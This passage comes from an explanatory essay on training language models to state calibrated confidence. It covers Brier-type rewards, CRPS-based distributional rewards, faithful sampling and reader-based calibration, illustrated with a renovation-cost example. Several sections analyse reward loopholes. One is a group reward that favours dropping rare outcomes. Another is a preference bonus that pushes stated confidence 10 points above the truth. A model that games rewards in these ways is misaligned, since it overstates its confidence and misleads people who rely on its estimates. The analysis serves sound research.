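The assumed spread of users still matters, because a small model cannot learn to be perfectly honest. Rewards that give more weight to cautious users penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and the trained models mostly leaned in the expected direction. A score that is good for evaluating a model can be a poor reward for training it. The most cautious reward in the comparison has the same formula as the Behavioral Alignment Score, and training with it cut accuracy on the easier questions in a difficult maths set from 53% to 33%, although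 in theory it gives no reason to answer wrongly.

### Results with the Brier-type reward

RLCR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 points to 3, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1% against 63.0%). On the six other question sets, its error was 21 points, which is still large but less than half that of the model trained only on correctness. The reward reduced the error more than the prompt did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its error only from 37 points to 34, while the RLCR model's error was 9 points without that analysis.

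RLCR does not make a model's confidences fully consistent. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. A user who asked twice could get two different answers, each with a stated confidence above 50%.

Developers can also apply a Brier-type penalty without reinforcement learning. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) let a model answer, then look at the probability it gives to each confidence level from 0 to 100. The penalty is the average squared gap between those levels and the outcome, weighted by the probabilities. It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the whole percentage closest to its true chance of being right. Training on HotpotQA cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's calibration error from 48 points to 4 on that dataset, and from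 28 to 11 on average across five datasets. A Qwen model improved much less, from 63 to 42 on HotpotQA. The models trained only on percentages but also got better at using "high", "medium" and "low", which are closer to how chat assistants usually talk.

### From one probability to a distribution

The loophole exists because the model selects the answer whose correctness it then predicts. In the landlord's question, whether the job costs more than $21,000 doesn't depend on what the model writes, so an ordinary Brier score is enough to train threshold probabilities.

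One final bill is enough to score forecasts for many budgets. If the bill is $28,000, the job exceeded budgets of $21,000 and $25,000 but not one of $35,000. Adding up the Brier scores for every possible budget gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores the whole distribution. Since the Brier score comes from averaging over unknown risk thresholds, the CRPS accounts for both unknown thresholds and unknown budgets. Getting a language model to produce a distribution is harder than scoring one.

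When a question has a few possible answers, the model can list them. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give three different answers in one reply, each with a probability. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared gap between probability and outcome. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, these lists contained about 18% more right answers than three separate replies from a model trained with RLCR to give one answer at a time, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But a user who reads only the first diagnosis would be worse off, because it was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

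The lists were also poorly calibrated on HotpotQA. The model's three probabilities tended to add up to 100%, even though the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. Its calibration error for the first answer was 31 points, compared with 13 for the single-answer model. A model that forecast renovation costs this way might divide 100% among three cost bands and leave no probability for hidden structural damage.

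### Rewarding useful spread

A developer can sample many estimates of a quantity from the model and treat them as a distribution. Training with the obvious reward, the negative squared error of each estimate, removes the spread that makes this useful. The expected reward is highest when an estimate equals the mean, so training pushes the model to write $22,700 every time.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, score the estimates together instead. Their reward for K estimates is the CRPS with its sign reversed:

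reward = −(average distance from the outcome) + ½ × (average distance between two estimates)

Each estimate then earns the difference between the reward with and without it. In the paper's example, scaled up to the price of a renovation, the estimates are $15,000, $20,000 and $40,000, and the bill is $25,000. The average distance from the bill is $10,000, and half the average distance between estimates is $5,556, so the reward is −4,444. Removing the $15,000 estimate changes the reward to −5,000, and removing either of the others changes it to −6,250. The $40,000 estimate therefore earns as much as the $20,000 one, although it misses by three times as much, because it is the only one above the bill. The $15,000 estimate adds little because the $20,000 one is also below the bill and is closer to it.

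Park and colleagues tested this on estimating the speed and memory use of computer programs and the properties of molecules. For program speed, the correlation between predicted and true rankings was 0.66, compared with 0.60 when they rewarded each estimate separately for squared error. They also report better-calibrated distributions. An assistant could use such samples to give the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of a renovation's cost, but it would have to generate many estimates for each question.

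The formula is biased when K is small because the average distance between estimates includes each one's distance from itself. That distance is always zero, so the average understates the true spread by a factor of (K − 1)/K. Park and colleagues used 12 estimates. If the rest of the training procedure made no difference, the best policy would be never to sample from the top or bottom 1/24 of the distribution. For the renovation, the model would never write a figure above about $47,500, although about 4% of jobs cost more. Averaging only the distances between separate estimates removes this bias.

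### Samples that match a stated distribution

You can infer a distribution from a model's samples only if the model samples according to its beliefs, and models often don't. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model to flip a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. In a broader test, it correctly identified the type and parameters of most distributions but sampled from them badly.

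One remedy is to draw a group of samples, measure how far their frequencies are from the stated probabilities, and reward the group when they are close. But with small groups, this reward favours models that never produce rare outcomes. In a group of 64 flips of the same coin, a perfect sampler usually gets no heads and occasionally gets one or more, so its frequency of heads differs from the stated 0.5% by 0.73 percentage points on average. A model that never produces heads is always off by only 0.5 points, so it earns a higher reward on average. The same reward could teach a model to leave out the rare structural failure that raises the renovation's mean cost by a third.

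Arabi and colleagues instead reward each sample separately. The reward is twice the difference between the stated probability of the sample's outcome and the frequency of that outcome among the other samples. Rare outcomes earn a positive reward when they appear too seldom among the other samples. Excluding each sample from its own count avoids most of the bias, but a small push towards common outcomes remains because the training method subtracts the group's average reward.

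This training lowered the probability of heads to 4.1%, which is far better than 67.8% but still eight times too high. On five types of distribution that the model had not trained on, the typical sampling error fell by 36%, with almost no loss of general ability. The method trains the model to sample faithfully from a stated distribution, but it does not check whether that distribution is right. If the model states that renovations cost half of what they do, it will learn to repeat that error in its samples.

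### Scoring what the reader believes

All of these rewards depend on what the model writes, but users act on what they understand. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, score the reader's forecast instead. The model writes a paragraph about a topic. A reader then uses the paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigned to the right answer.

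This reward heavily penalizes both confident mistakes and paragraphs so vague that the reader learns nothing. The model can use any wording, such as "I estimate a 30% chance" or "I am fairly sure", as long as readers draw the right conclusion from it.

To train Llama 2 7B, the researchers first sampled many of its paragraphs on each topic and had a stronger model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Llama learned to imitate these summaries. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve its paragraphs, with a small model making the reader's forecasts because asking people to forecast after every attempt would be too slow.

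Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs than from those of a similar model trained only to be factual, and the forecasts were at least about as accurate. The benefit carried over to science questions and biographies, which the model had not trained on. The model also made less precise claims in the biographies, which partly explains why more of them were true.

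In the renovation example, a developer could show people the assistant's reply, ask them how likely the cost is to exceed each of several budgets, and score their answers against the final bill. This would show whether "around $20,000" leaves people too sure of the cost. But the stand-in reader would have to make the same mistakes people do. Band and colleagues trained theirs on a language model's forecasts, and a model might correctly interpret "an 85% chance", which bus riders seemed to treat as near certainty. Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore what they already knew, but a homeowner usually has a guess of their own.

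In principle, a developer could reward the model for the user's actual gains and losses. Band and colleagues decided against this because it would require tracking how people used what they learned from a reply in later decisions, and then determining which results were due to the reply.

### Scarce outcomes

A developer can check a maths answer in a second but must wait months for a renovation's final bill, and a single bill is little evidence of whether a stated probability was right. Suppose the true chance of exceeding the budget is 46% for every job, and one model states 46% while another states 56%. The first model's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average, but chance moves the difference on a single job by about 0.1 in either direction. The developer would need about 400 final bills for the average difference to reach two standard errors.

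A distribution is easier to learn when each question has several observed outcomes. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on Airbnb listings that each had at least four observed prices. The model reads a description and predicts 99 quantiles of the price. Showing a 1.7-billion-parameter model eight similar listings with their price distributions cut its average percentage error from 32.6% to 29.3%, and giving each quantile its own place in the input cut it to 27.2%. That last change also made the 90% intervals about a quarter as wide, but it hardly improved the CRPS, so the narrower intervals were less of an improvement than they appear.

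A homeowner renovates a kitchen once, so each job description usually comes with only one bill. Pinball loss can still recover the quantiles from many such jobs, but developers should be careful about summarising outcomes before training. Zhu and colleagues show that a model trained with pinball loss on the median of several outcomes learns the spread of medians, which is narrower than the spread of individual outcomes. A developer who trained on the middle of three builders' quotes would therefore get ranges that are too narrow for the final bill.

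### Everyday advice

Training on questions with quick answers would avoid the shortage if calibration carried over to other subjects, and it partly does. The Qwen3 model that Wu and colleagues trained only on maths also became less overconfident on SimpleQA's short factual questions. Its calibration error there fell from 82 points to 46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while GPT-5's was 10. But the small model was right only 6% of the time, so its stated confidence still averaged roughly 50%.

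The experiments above used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most tested whether training on one set of exam-like questions carried over to another. A homeowner's question leaves out details, has no answer key and may depend on local prices that were not in the model's training data. A model trained to report its uncertainty accurately on algebra problems may still be overconfident about plumbers' rates when its information is out of date.

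### Raters who prefer confidence

Chat models also learn from preference ratings, in which people, or models that imitate them, choose the better of two replies. The raters rarely know how an estimate turned out, so they may reward the reply that sounds more certain. Damani and colleagues cite research, including a 2025 study of training on human feedback, in which models that started out well calibrated became overconfident after reinforcement learning. Raters penalising hedging could explain this, but rewards based only on whether an answer is right can also produce overconfidence.

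The experiments on advice suggest that people's reactions to a hedge depend on how it is worded. If raters react the same way, a range with a stated probability should survive preference training better than "I'm not sure, but...", unless a competing reply gives a narrower range.

Even a small additional reward for stated confidence would make a model trained with the Brier-type reward overstate its confidence. Suppose the preference score adds 0.2 × s to the reward, where s is the stated confidence. The expected total is then 2ps − s² + 0.2s, which is highest at s = p + 0.1, so the model's stated confidence is 10 percentage points too high. This lowers the Brier-type part of the reward by only 0.01, which a developer might not notice. If a job has a 65% chance of staying within the landlord's budget, the model would report 75%. The landlord would see a 25% chance of an overrun instead of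 35%, decline the $1,500 credit line, and be $250 worse off on average.
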